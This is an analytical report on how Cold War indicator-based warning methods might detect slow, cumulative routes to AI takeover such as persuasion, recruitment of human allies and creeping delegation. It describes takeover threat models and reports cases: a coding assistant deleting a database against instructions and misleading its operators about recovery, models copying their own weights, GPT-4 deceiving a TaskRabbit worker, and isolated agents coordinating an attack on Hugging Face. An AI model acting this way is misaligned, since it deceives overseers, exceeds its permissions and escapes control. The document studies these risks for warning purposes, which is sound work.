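# Adapting event-based warning methods to slow, cumulative routes to AI takeover

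## Warning by indicators, and the slow routes to AI takeover

In warning intelligence, analysts try to detect an attack while the attacker is still preparing it. The United States and its allies developed the method in the early Cold War, largely because they feared another Pearl Harbor. Its main tool is a list, written in advance, of the things an enemy would do before striking. The method can be called event-based warning because analysts use it to look for preparations for one discrete hostile act, such as an invasion or a cyberattack.

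Some AI researchers worry about an AI takeover, in which AI systems rather than people come to control what happens to society, and people can no longer take that control back. A sudden takeover would be roughly the sort of event that warning analysts have always watched for. But several writers think a takeover could also come by a slow route, through a series of small gains in influence, none of them decisive. How much event-based warning could help against a slow takeover depends on how such warning works.

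### From an imagined attack to a warning

Two American practitioners described the method in some detail. Cynthia Grabo worked on strategic warning for the US government for three decades, and her *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) is a shortened public version of the classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. Thomas Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, an article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1959), described the system while his colleagues were still building it.

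Warning analysts start by imagining an attack. Patton wanted them to assume that the Soviet Union was looking for a good moment to start a war, that it would try for maximum surprise, perhaps during a calm period, and that it might decide to attack without the forces Americans would think necessary. He accepted that any of these assumptions could be wrong in a given case, but he wanted them to shape how analysts read the news. Under them, analysts were always to treat a military exercise as a deployment, a change in readiness or a possible rehearsal.

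Analysts work backwards from the imagined attack to the preparations it would require. Grabo named three sources for this step, which are logic and long precedent, the particular enemy's military doctrine, and its behaviour in recent crises. Logic and precedent cover what any country must do, such as supply its forces, move or at least alert them, and issue the order. For recent behaviour, she preferred crises that had ended in fighting, because in the others nobody could be sure which observed moves had been preparations for war. Patton added a test of commitment, asking which steps a state would take only, or most probably, after it had decided to fight.

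The result is an indicator list. An indicator is a sign, listed in advance, that analysts would expect to see if the threat were developing. An indication is evidence that the sign has appeared. *A Study in Indications Methodology*, by Ramsey and Boerner, describes the list used at the National Indications Center, the Washington staff that did this work full time. It had 123 indicators: 28 on intercontinental strike forces, 62 on general military activity and 33 on civilian life. They included the movement of tankers and long-range bombers to forward bases, cancelled leave, the widespread building of shelters, and the recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad. Another was "Active reconnaissance by aircraft, submarines or surface vessels". A Soviet Tu-95 bomber's flight over the American carrier *Constellation* was an indication for that entry.

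Patton sorted indicators into four stages, from long-range preparations that did not yet commit the enemy to war, through medium and short range, to the moves immediately before an attack. The stages were meant to help analysts judge how close the danger was, but most lists had dropped them by the time Grabo wrote. The order of the steps was a poor guide to how soon an attack would come. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited there for more than three months. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army had made all its preparations in a few days.

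The next step is to look for the indicators. Patton planned a separate list for each kind of observer. Embassy staff in Moscow would watch for closed subway stations and for fire engines missing from their usual places, which might confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations had begun. Rail travellers would have a list of things visible from a train window. In practice, according to Grabo, field collectors kept the list in the safe and almost never received a question tied to an item on it. She suspected that the list mainly helped the analysts who wrote it, because writing it forced them to think through the enemy's steps one at a time.

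Analysts can learn little from an observation without a baseline, a record of what is normal. Patton proposed routinely monitoring selected targets solely to notice departures from normal activity, reasoning that a change at a minor site might reflect something larger elsewhere. His colleagues kept card files, running summaries and long rolls of chart paper so that they could compare this week's report with one from months earlier. Grabo thought the long record mattered more than the latest news. New indications often dried up ten days or two weeks before an attack, and an analyst who read only current reports could conclude that the danger was passing. Comparison with a baseline assumes, however, that what is normal stays the same. A shifting baseline, one that moves with the change it is meant to reveal, makes that change look small.

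The next step is deciding whether to raise the level of warning. Patton's criterion was a pattern of activity consistent with some stage of preparation for war, and once analysts thought they saw one, they could use the list to decide what else to look for. Warnings were to become gradually firmer. Analysts might express only unease at first. Later they would warn that war might be close if certain further things happened, and finally that they were convinced an attack was coming. The Watch Committee, a panel of senior officers from the main intelligence agencies, met every Wednesday to weigh the evidence and issued a printed report on Friday. In a crisis its members could work faster, and a conclusion sometimes reached the White House less than an hour after they were called to meet. They never saw anything close to the full list of indicators. Grabo cautions that even a great national mobilisation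 may involve only a small fraction of the listed actions, and that good intelligence collection will detect only a fraction of those.

The final step is to tell someone who can act, and to make sure they have understood. Grabo's main example is the Chinese intervention in the Korean War. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the war if American and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel. American forces first detected Chinese troops in Korea around 26 October, and they took prisoners and identified units. By 15 November the interagency committee in Washington had reached a judgement that, on Grabo's reading, gave substantial warning of a major intervention. When the Chinese offensive began on 26 November, nobody had ordered a halt to the advance towards the Chinese border or prepared defences against an attack. People remember the episode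 as an intelligence failure, and Grabo accepts that verdict in the sense that the warning failed because no action followed, even though the evidence and the judgement existed.

Korea also shows why intelligence services separate strategic from tactical warning. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* (1987) defines tactical warning as warning that comes when an attack is under way or so imminent that nobody can call the forces back. During the Cold War it depended on radar and similar devices, and Ramsey and Boerner thought it would give American forces a few hours at most. Strategic warning comes early enough for decision-makers to take countermeasures and, at best, avoid the conflict. It is a judgement that an attack is probable, with or without a date, and analysts can sometimes reach it weeks or months ahead. It provides lead time, which is the time between a usable warning and the point after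 which action no longer helps.

### Takeover without an attack

Official documents on AI tend to define loss of control, a term related to takeover. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report describes systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Takeover goes further, because AI systems end up holding the power that people have lost. A company could lose control of a model that then does very little, and this would not be a takeover.

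The same survey cites a distinction between active and passive loss of control. In the active kind, an AI system works to undermine human control. In the passive kind, people stop exercising meaningful oversight, for whatever reason. Analysts using event-based warning have an obvious opponent to watch when the loss is active, but may have none when it is passive.

The best-known early account of a slow route is *What failure looks like* (2019), a blog post by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious AI surprises its makers, was probably wrong, and he described two alternatives.

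The first route does not require an AI that seeks power. Trial and error works very well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. People can use it to learn how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob work out whether he should. Machine learning makes the first kind of task much easier and helps less with the second, so society gets steadily better at hitting measurable targets that only roughly represent what people want. Christiano's examples include police forces that raise the public's reported sense of security, at first by preventing crime and eventually by hiding their own failures. For a while, people notice problems and fix them. Later, the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning and are left to the same trial and error. Christiano doubted there would be a discrete point at which a consensus recognised that things had gone wrong.

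Christiano's second scenario does require power-seeking, which he calls influence-seeking. Training keeps whatever performs well. A system that wants influence has a reason to perform well, because that is how it gains more influence, so training may select such systems without anyone intending it. Early on, they make themselves useful and look harmless. The breakdown comes later, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack, when society depends so heavily on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Christiano also allowed for a quieter ending in which military leaders issue an order and find that nothing obeys it. The failed order would be tactical warning at best, with no lead time left. He added that if people are good at stopping small failures before then, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into a larger response.

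In 2025, Atoosa Kasirzadeh introduced the usual terms for fast and slow existential risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, overwhelming event, while an accumulative risk builds up from many smaller harms. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of her argument, lists the harms she combines: manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and the infringement of rights. In her account, these harms together weaken the systems that would normally absorb a shock, until society collapses. This can happen without anyone planning it, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) accordingly classes accumulative loss of control as unintentional, with many AI systems involved and no single agent behind it. Such accounts usually still include an event,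 the shock that brings down the weakened society, but it comes at the end and need not be an attack.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes a route with no final shock. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and these systems need human labour and thought to run, which obliges them to keep people reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always held. If AI systems take over most of the work, both reasons weaken. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care about its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. None of this requires coordinated power-seeking by AI systems, and the paper argues that aligning each system with its designer's intentions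 would not be enough to prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic influence falls towards nothing. GDP would rise throughout, so anyone choosing what to watch could not rely on the ordinary measures of how a country is doing, which would show no sign of trouble and might well be reassuring.

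### Three slow routes

These accounts describe whole societies over long periods. Warning is easier with something smaller to follow, and the accounts divide fairly naturally into three routes, though these would probably overlap in any real case. The sequences here are illustrations.

**Steady persuasion** is a gradual shift in what people believe and want, caused by the AI systems they consult. Suppose a government ministry uses an AI adviser that its developer tunes on something easy to measure, such as user satisfaction or how often users follow its advice. Staff first ask it for factual summaries, then ask it to draft options, and after a year or two ask which option is best. Its summaries lean slightly but consistently towards whatever keeps those measures high. Eventually the ministry reviews whether AI advisers should have a smaller role. The officials who write the review have formed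 their views with the adviser's help, and they find the case for a reduction weak. This can happen whether the system has no aims beyond its training target, as in Christiano's first picture, or gives sensible advice in order to be consulted more widely, as in his second.

**Recruitment of human allies** means that people come to defend an AI system's position for reasons of their own. Suppose an AI system runs a profitable logistics business. Its owners hire lobbyists to keep regulators away from it, suppliers and customers come to depend on it, and some of the people who deal with the system every day grow fond of it and say so in public. When a regulator proposes to shut it down, all the opposition comes from people with ordinary interests, acting lawfully. Christiano mentions this route only in passing, when he expects many humans to sympathise with AI systems in a conflict. Kulveit and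 colleagues describe a version that doesn't require a scheming AI, in which companies that profit from replacing people use the proceeds to influence policy and public opinion. Of the three routes, this one depends most on power-seeking, since recruitment in the strict sense requires a recruiter with a purpose, although a popular product will find defenders even if nobody plans it.

**Creeping delegation** is the gradual transfer of decisions from people to AI systems through small, usually authorised steps. For example, a retailer lets an AI system suggest suppliers, and a human buyer approves each order. The buyer approves nearly everything, so the company allows the system to place small orders alone, and later larger ones. It stops training new buyers because the job seems to have no future. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment and point out that it speeds up the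 expected change. Competitors have also delegated their purchasing, so a firm that insisted on human approval would be slower and more expensive than they are. Some years later, management decides to return purchasing to people and finds that nobody in the firm can do it. The same process could occur in hiring, lending, investment and public administration, even if no AI system had goals of its own.

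Christiano described where this last route leads in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). He imagined a world that had handed its work to something like 100 billion AI employees. By then, he thought, it would be too late to turn back, because people who wanted to would have no other way to get the work done, and the collective system could stop them if they tried.

### Would people not notice and stop it?

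The main objection to slow scenarios is that they leave out resistance. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises it against Kasirzadeh and against Kulveit and colleagues. He observes that both accounts rely heavily on feedback that only ever makes matters worse, so societies slide towards disaster with no meaningful opposition. In the history of technology, he argues, inventions provoke movements for and against them, countries adopt them at different speeds, and trends sometimes reverse. People also respond to what they expect a technology to do, as depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down. The anticipation of powerful AI could therefore set off serious conflict long before any quiet loss of control was complete.

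Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that humans would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They reply that pressure on one system spreads to the others. People might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies with growing profits from AI will be trying to influence both the state and public opinion at the same time. Each time people lose influence, they also lose some of their means of resisting the next loss. Christiano does expect opposition, including badly aimed populist reform movements and a few states that slow AI down and then fall behind economically and militarily.

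The reply is too strong if it means that resistance must fail, because it describes pressures without showing whether they would overcome an organised backlash.

The reply does explain why resistance could come too late. For warning, the disagreement is mostly about how long people can still act. Early notice is very valuable if Jedlička is right that people who notice the change can still reverse it, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, it is useful only while people still have the leverage to act on it.

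In the comments under Christiano's post, Carl Shulman raised a separate doubt. He thought a partial loss of control would be unstable, because people with fairly well aligned AI systems would use them to build better ones and undo the damage, and if people had lost the power to undo it, the loss would soon be nearly total. Christiano had allowed earlier in the exchange that the slow period might be short. He expected dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before an enormous acceleration of progress, so the period in which people lose control could look brief to an onlooker, perhaps about a year. He still placed the real failure in that period because it holds the last chances to act.

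A route is therefore slow if no single step decides the outcome, even though the whole process may not take long. Most of the steps are lawful, many are useful to the people who take them, and the route may not end in an attack from which an analyst could work backwards. It is unclear whether a method that relies on detecting steps towards an event can warn of a change that has no such event.

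## What event-based warning assumes, and where slow routes break it

The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) is a training aid for analysts who try to foresee wars, revolutions and economic crises. Its author, a senior CIA analyst, spent a sabbatical studying more than two dozen cases since 1939 in which events surprised the intelligence services of major powers. A short passage gives three reasons why military indicators work: states cannot go to war without military preparations, outsiders who look for these preparations can detect many of them, and many are so expensive and so disruptive to the civilian economy that a government would not make them lightly or as a bluff.

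These facts about war might not hold for another kind of threat. If a threat required no particular steps, analysts would have no reliable list to work from. If they couldn't observe the steps, the list would be useless, and if the steps took little effort, finding one would reveal little about anyone's intentions.

### Necessary, visible and costly

An army needs fuel, ammunition and orders before it can invade, so analysts who see no sign of them can worry slightly less about an invasion. Creeping delegation also has a necessary step, almost by definition, because AI systems cannot end up making a retailer's purchasing decisions unless somebody hands those decisions over. But each decision handed over is already a small part of the loss, so there is no gap between preparation and act, as there is when a bomber moves to a forward base before an attack. Analysts would get lead time only by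 noticing the transfers while people could still reverse them.

Recruitment is less tied to particular steps. Any one of the groups that defended the AI-run logistics business might have been enough to protect it, so an analyst who found no lobbying could not conclude that it lacked protection. Persuasion requires people to consult the system, but they already do so for ordinary reasons. It also requires the system's answers to lean in some direction, and nobody knows how much lean would be enough, whereas military analysts had rough estimates of the forces an invasion would take.

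The second condition, visibility, depends on who has access to the evidence. A satellite can photograph a tank park without the owner's permission, but most records of a slow route are inside private organisations. The retailer's managers know how large an order their system may place without approval. Thousands of other firms have similar rules, and no outsider sees them all. Some of the lobbying for an AI business may be on public registers, and people who are fond of an AI system often say so openly, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the system encouraged either. Persuasion happens in private conversations, and a slight bias might be noticeable only to someone who compared thousands of them.

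AI systems are in one respect easier to watch than the Soviet army was, because developers can store what their systems write and which tools they use. No Cold War intelligence service had a full transcript of the opposing general staff's discussions. The CIA author counted preparations as visible if they were "at least potentially discernable". Many steps on a slow route would meet that standard if developers and their customers kept such records and let outsiders examine them.

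The biggest difference between slow routes and war is that preparing for war is expensive, while steps on a slow route usually benefit whoever takes them. The CIA aid cites a scholar of surprise who considered large-scale mobilisation the best predictor of major military operations, because it takes so much away from the civilian economy. A government with no plans to fight would rarely mobilise on that scale. On the slow routes, the retailer saves wages, the ministry gets its briefings sooner, and the logistics company's allies make money. Firms would take these steps whether or not any AI system was seeking power, so analysts could infer very little from them about intent. Resisting is more expensive, for example because it means training buyers whom the company seldom needs.

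A power-seeking system might still reveal itself by sacrificing performance for influence. If an AI adviser accepted lower satisfaction scores to stop officials consulting a rival system, that would be strong evidence of power-seeking, because an adviser tuned for satisfaction has no ordinary reason to do it. But if Christiano is right that such a system gains influence by performing well, it would seldom need to make that sacrifice.

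Political crises can also help analysts of sudden attacks decide when to look hard. The CIA author quotes Richard Betts, a scholar of surprise attack, who found no significant case in the twentieth century of a major attack without a political crisis beforehand. A slow route to AI takeover need not involve a crisis, and it might do most of its damage in calm, prosperous years.

### Three kinds of surprise

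The CIA author did not expect one method to work for everything, and divided surprises into three types. Sudden hostile action is a deliberate blow by a unified actor against an unprepared opponent, such as Pearl Harbor or a military coup, and usually takes days at most. System shock is the abrupt failure or transformation of a complex system, such as the fall of the Shah of Iran or the breakdown of an alliance. People's actions cause it, but nobody has planned the outcome. Tectonic transformation is a large, cumulative change over years or decades, such as the Industrial Revolution or the growth of China's economy since the late 1970s. Huge numbers of people and institutions take part, and none controls the whole.

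The description of tectonic transformation fits the slow routes well. People usually know about the force behind the change but are surprised by its consequences. These are "hidden in plain sight", spread so widely that no observer can monitor them all. People often grasp the scale only after an "epiphany", an event that exposes how much has already changed. AI adoption could follow this pattern, since everyone knows it is happening but few people could say how it has affected their ability to manage without it.

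For tectonic transformation, the author considered traditional intelligence sources even less useful than for system shocks. The aid recommends that analysts seek outside opinions and new kinds of data, and discuss the main drivers and technologies with experts from many disciplines. It also recommends looking for historical precedents, borrowing analogies from the sciences and writing scenarios. It does not recommend warning indicators for this type. In the summary chart of the three types, the advice to regularly monitor indicators appears only under sudden hostile action. The chapter on system shocks discusses indicators of political instability, but reports that efforts to find universal ones have had only modest success.

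One recommendation for all three types, the stability audit, comes closer to monitoring slow change. It is a regular survey in which analysts answer questions about their assumptions, possible surprises and how the system they study is changing. Repeated audits can expose a gradual weakening, but they collect opinions, which can shift along with the thing they are about.

Intelligence analysts have a concept of warning broad enough to cover slow change. In *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, Davis (2003) uses "tactical warning" for specific incidents and "strategic warning" for changes in the character or level of a threat, which would include a slow takeover. But the CIA aid lacks a way to measure such a change, because scenarios and expert discussion can help analysts to imagine it but not to judge how far it has gone.

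A slow takeover might also be harder to detect than an ordinary tectonic transformation, because it could have a deliberate actor behind it. The CIA aid allows its types to overlap, but in its account of the Cuban Missile Crisis each type describes a different development: the growth of Soviet power and missile technology was a tectonic transformation, the collapse of Batista's government was a system shock, and Khrushchev's secret deployment of missiles was a sudden hostile action. In Christiano's influence-seeking scenario, a single development would have features of two types. AI systems would pursue influence, as a hostile actor might, while the visible result looked like economic and social change that nobody was directing.

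The aid contains a few human examples of hostile actors who acted gradually. Hitler repeatedly seized an advantage by surprise and then assured other governments that it was the last time. Revolutionary groups have built strength in secret until they were ready for open violence. In both cases, the build-up led to open acts that outsiders could recognise as hostile. Analysts of hybrid threats, in which a hostile state uses many small, deniable measures, study something closer to a slow takeover.

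A hidden actor would undermine the advice for both types. Analysts who ask outside experts about a tectonic change assume that nobody is influencing what the experts think, but the experts may rely on the same AI advisers as everyone else. Analysts of hostile actors look for mobilisation and increasingly violent language, but a system that gains influence by being helpful would display neither. The CIA author also observed that the victim of a surprise attack usually knows afterwards roughly what happened and who is responsible, but doubted that future cyber or biological attacks would always provide this clarity. A slow takeover might not provide it at any stage.

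This argument applies only to the versions of the slow route in which AI systems seek power. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is tectonic throughout, and Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk ends in a system shock. Even AI systems that seek influence might be numerous and uncoordinated, and so not the unified actor the CIA author had in mind.

### A warning scale for AI

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the indicator method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly wrote it at the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Kelly previously worked for the FBI and on the staff of the US National Security Council. They based their framework mainly on four closed meetings between April and October 2025 with people from leading AI companies, safety research organisations, universities and policy institutes. They also interviewed AI researchers and engineers and ran two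 simulated crises. The framework covers only large language models and agents built on them.

The framework has seven indicators. Scheming means covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Deception means systematically creating false beliefs in people, and manipulation means exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight. Self-preservation means avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement. Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond what the operators allow. Goal misgeneralisation means competently pursuing an objective that worked in training but was not the intended one. Model and behaviour drift means that a system gradually becomes less aligned as people use and update it.

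Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe eleven groups of cases in which some of these behaviours have appeared, mostly in experiments. They write that all seven indicators have appeared, but they assign none of the groups to unauthorised resource acquisition. One group could belong there, since it includes test models that copied what they believed to be their own weights to another server.

The indicators feed into a scale of warning levels, in which "production" means real use outside a test.

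| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; indicators that appear with greater frequency, sophistication or coordination |
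| 4 | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

The models for this scale included Britain's terrorism threat levels and the World Health Organization's pandemic phases. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explained that she and her co-authors had looked at how incidents move from research settings to production and then become widespread. The report does not test the scale against past cases or give numbers for "multiple" or "widespread". Verma and her co-authors also decline to say which level applies today.

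One of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' own cases shows how much the wording of Level 4 matters. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. The researchers interpret this as deception, self-preservation and scheming, which are three separate indicators, and the case also involved concealment and measurable harm. The incident therefore meets several of the conditions for Level 4, and qualifies if any one of them is enough. It does not qualify if all of them must hold, because such incidents would also have to be widespread, and the researchers call this one isolated and quickly contained.

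None of the scale's conditions covers a gradual loss of control that produces no incidents, even though its authors expect control to erode gradually. They write that models may build up influence "in subtle, compounding ways", and Tkeshelashvili said in the interview that the worst danger was "losing control so gradually that we don't notice until it's too late". In a thought experiment about the Soviet Union, they distinguish losing control *of* an AI system that breaks through its restrictions from losing control *to* AI systems as people hand over one responsibility after another. But they define an indicator as a behaviour of an AI system, so it doesn't count as an indication when people stop checking, stop training successors or forget how to do a job.

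The framework does contain two elements suited to slow change. The drift indicator concerns gradual decline, which can be observed only by testing a system repeatedly. Level 3 also covers indicators that were once rare anomalies but now appear more often, so their increasing frequency can raise the level even if no single incident is serious.

Drift and the frequency clause are both narrower than they first appear. Drift is a change in the model, but on some slow routes the model stays the same while the people around it change. The frequency clause applies only where there are incidents to count, and it doesn't specify what to compare the count with. If AI use tripled while incidents doubled, incidents would be more frequent even though the average use had become safer.

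Tkeshelashvili and colleagues promised to keep monitoring and to publish advice on reducing the risk. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's web page for *AI Loss of Control Risk* still included the promise to monitor and did not mention a later edition.

### Where the slow routes would register

Researchers have already reported indications in experiments, so the scale as a whole cannot be at Level 0. We can still ask what each slow route would contribute by itself.

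Steady persuasion might register at Level 1. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate goal misgeneralisation with a chatbot that learned from satisfaction scores to agree with its users, much like the ministry's AI adviser described earlier, and researchers could reproduce that behaviour in a laboratory. One outrageous answer to a minister might reach Level 2 as an isolated production incident, but a slight bias across thousands of reasonable answers would not, because no single answer would be an incident. Evaluators might also miss manipulation by testing the system on the wrong people. The report cites experiments in which language models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2 per cent of all users, and behaved properly with the rest.

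The drift indicator would help if the adviser's lean grew over time and someone asked it the same questions every month. If the adviser had leaned by the same amount since its first day, the indicator would show no drift, even while the views of the officials who consulted it kept shifting in the direction it leaned.

Recruitment would register only if the system broke a rule or deceived someone. In a test before GPT-4's release, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment. This is a Level 1 indication, and the same behaviour in ordinary use would be Level 2. The logistics business would probably not register, since its owners had authorised the lobbying and its customers had sound commercial reasons to support it. If an investigation later found that the system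 had secretly organised the support, the case might combine manipulation, deception and scheming, and the warning could then go straight from nothing to Level 4.

Creeping delegation would trigger none of the seven indicators for most of its course, because the retailer's system does what its owners have asked and stays within its permissions. The first sign would come when managers tried to return purchasing to people and failed. The company would then meet part of the description of Level 5, because its attempt at correction would be ineffective, even though its AI system had never misbehaved.

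When the interviewer asked what separated Level 3 from Level 4, Verma said it was whether people could still reverse what was happening. This is a better test, and by that standard the retailer's position worsened every time an experienced buyer left. But the published conditions for Level 4 include no measure of reversibility. To apply Verma's test to a company with no incidents, someone would have to find out how long it would take to restore human purchasing.

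### The case for watching events anyway

A defender of event-based warning could accept all this and still expect slow routes to produce events. If a society relied on millions of AI systems, some would be clumsy and might be caught lying to a customer or offering an official a favour. An outage might reveal that a hospital could no longer draw up its own staff rota. Such incidents would be a sample of what was happening unseen, so a rise in their number could be evidence of a wider change.

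The sample would be biased, with more clumsy systems than skilful ones and more forbidden behaviour than authorised dependence. It would also change as people responded to it. If developers corrected every system they caught lying, they would be left with honest systems and systems whose lies had gone undetected, both of which would produce fewer incidents. A falling incident count could therefore mean that the problem was disappearing or that it had become harder to detect.

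The defender's other argument is that a slow takeover may end in an open seizure. AI systems that had gathered influence quietly might eventually use force or refuse to give something back. Either would be a discrete hostile act, with preparations that analysts could look for as they always have.

Events are also more likely than trends to make people act. One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. It happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought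 the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

Event-based warning suits this kind of case, which comes close to meeting all three of the CIA author's conditions. The agents had to reach a network outside the test and needed some way to coordinate a group attack, and both activities left records that an investigator could examine. The steps probably took the agents little effort, but they were forbidden. A forbidden step can be as informative to an analyst as one that takes great effort, because a system following its instructions would have no ordinary reason to take it. The authorised steps on a slow route require neither great effort nor rule-breaking.

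Tkeshelashvili and colleagues published their framework five months before the break-in, and several of their indicators fit the incident. The agents acquired unauthorised access and coordinated to get around human control, which the framework includes under manipulation. The incident's level is harder to determine. The agents were taking part in an evaluation, which suggests Level 1, but they harmed a real company, which suggests a much higher level.

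OpenAI's response supports the argument that events lead to action. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the company had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. A graph of gradually rising dependence on AI seems unlikely to prompt a similar pause.

### How much time a late event would leave

Nobody gave a useful warning before the Hugging Face break-in. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. Checking for unsanctioned communication between agents might have given an earlier warning, if the agents were using the message board before they attacked.

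The delay was tolerable because OpenAI ran the agents, so its staff could still contain them, and could do so without relying on them. When people keep that ability, a warning can be useful even if it comes after the event. A slow route gradually removes the ability, and people may not be alerted until they first try to use it and fail.

Suppose the retailer would need eighteen months to hire and train a new purchasing department, and its stock would last three weeks if the AI system stopped placing orders. Managers who discover the problem before the system acts against them may be all right, because they can leave it running while the new buyers learn the job. If they discover it because the system has begun to act against them, they have three weeks to do eighteen months' work. To be useful, a warning would have had to come more than a year earlier.

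The margin would be even smaller if many firms had delegated their purchasing at the same time, because few experienced buyers would be left to teach new ones. If the slow period lasted only the year or so that Christiano suggested, it would end before the retailer had finished retraining.

An AI system seeking power would also have some choice about when to act openly, and it would have good reason to wait until people depended on it heavily, just as a military attacker tries to strike when the defender is least ready. An open seizure would therefore tend to come when little lead time remained. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their own scale, since by Level 4 the systems may already be in use everywhere and people may be too slow to contain them.

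A warning early enough to help the retailer would have to come while it still employed buyers. There would be no incident to report then, and the evidence would be ordinary business information, such as how many buyers remained and how often they overruled the system.

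## What can be measured on each slow route

Suppose the retailer's managers started watching for trouble while they still had buyers, using a Cold War-style checklist. One entry might be "the AI system places orders without human approval". The answer changes from no to yes in the first year or two and then stays yes, whether the system is buying printer paper or all the Christmas stock, so the managers can learn nothing more from the entry after they first tick it.

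Analysts would learn more from a trend indicator than from a yes-or-no question. A trend indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly in the same way, so that the direction and speed of change can serve as a warning. For example, analysts could record each month what share of spending went out without a human approving it. A yes-or-no question works for a bomber at a forward base because even one bomber there is unusual. The early steps on a slow route are ordinary, and many organisations that use AI have already taken some of them, so analysts need to ask how much is happening and how fast it is changing.

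Some Cold War indicators were matters of degree. The National Indications Center's list included the widespread building of shelters, and analysts had to judge how many shelters counted as widespread. But they could stop counting once they were convinced that an attack was coming. On a slow route that moment may never come, so what analysts choose to count matters much more.

### Rate, total and reversibility

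The rate of delegation is the number of decisions that people hand over to AI in a given period. The total is the number of decisions that AI now makes, which equals last month's total plus those handed over since, minus any that people have taken back. Reversibility is how long the organisation would need to take them all back. Invented figures for the retailer, which buys 200 product lines, show how far these three measures can diverge.

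| | Lines handed over that month | Lines in the system's hands | Time to restore human purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 10 | 45 | 2 weeks |
| Month 18 | 12 | 170 | 4 months |
| Month 36 | 1 | 200 | 9 months |
| Month 48 | 0 | 200 | 18 months |

A manager who followed only the rate might think in month 36 that the company had become more cautious, when it had run out of lines to hand over. The total is a better guide until then, but it can't go above 200. During the fourth year the last experienced buyers leave, and the only figure that changes much is the time needed to replace them.

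A high level of delegation can also be fairly harmless. Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a typical flight, but the pilots keep practising and can take the controls in seconds. A small firm that has delegated only its payroll might be in more trouble if none of its remaining staff know how to do payroll.

Measuring reversibility in time has the advantage that analysts can compare it directly with lead time.

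The same quantities exist on the other routes, but they are harder to measure. For persuasion, the rate is how far AI systems move people's opinions in a month, and the total is the difference between what people now think and what they would have thought without the systems' influence. Reversibility is how quickly their views would recover if they stopped consulting the systems. For recruitment, an analyst could count an AI system's new supporters each month and its total supporters, and estimate how long a developer or regulator would need to withdraw the system over their objections.

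### Persuasion in one conversation

Measuring the effect of the ministry's AI adviser would require knowing what the officials would have thought without it. Experimenters can estimate this kind of effect by choosing at random who talks to an AI system and comparing their views with those of people who don't.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI and expert humans persuade people. The team, which includes researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran the experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, and registered its plans before collecting the data. The team released a first version in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.

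In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. Some talked to an AI system and others to a human, both trying to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them which. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The results are in points on the rating scale, and the effects of the human persuaders are measured against the control group.

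| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
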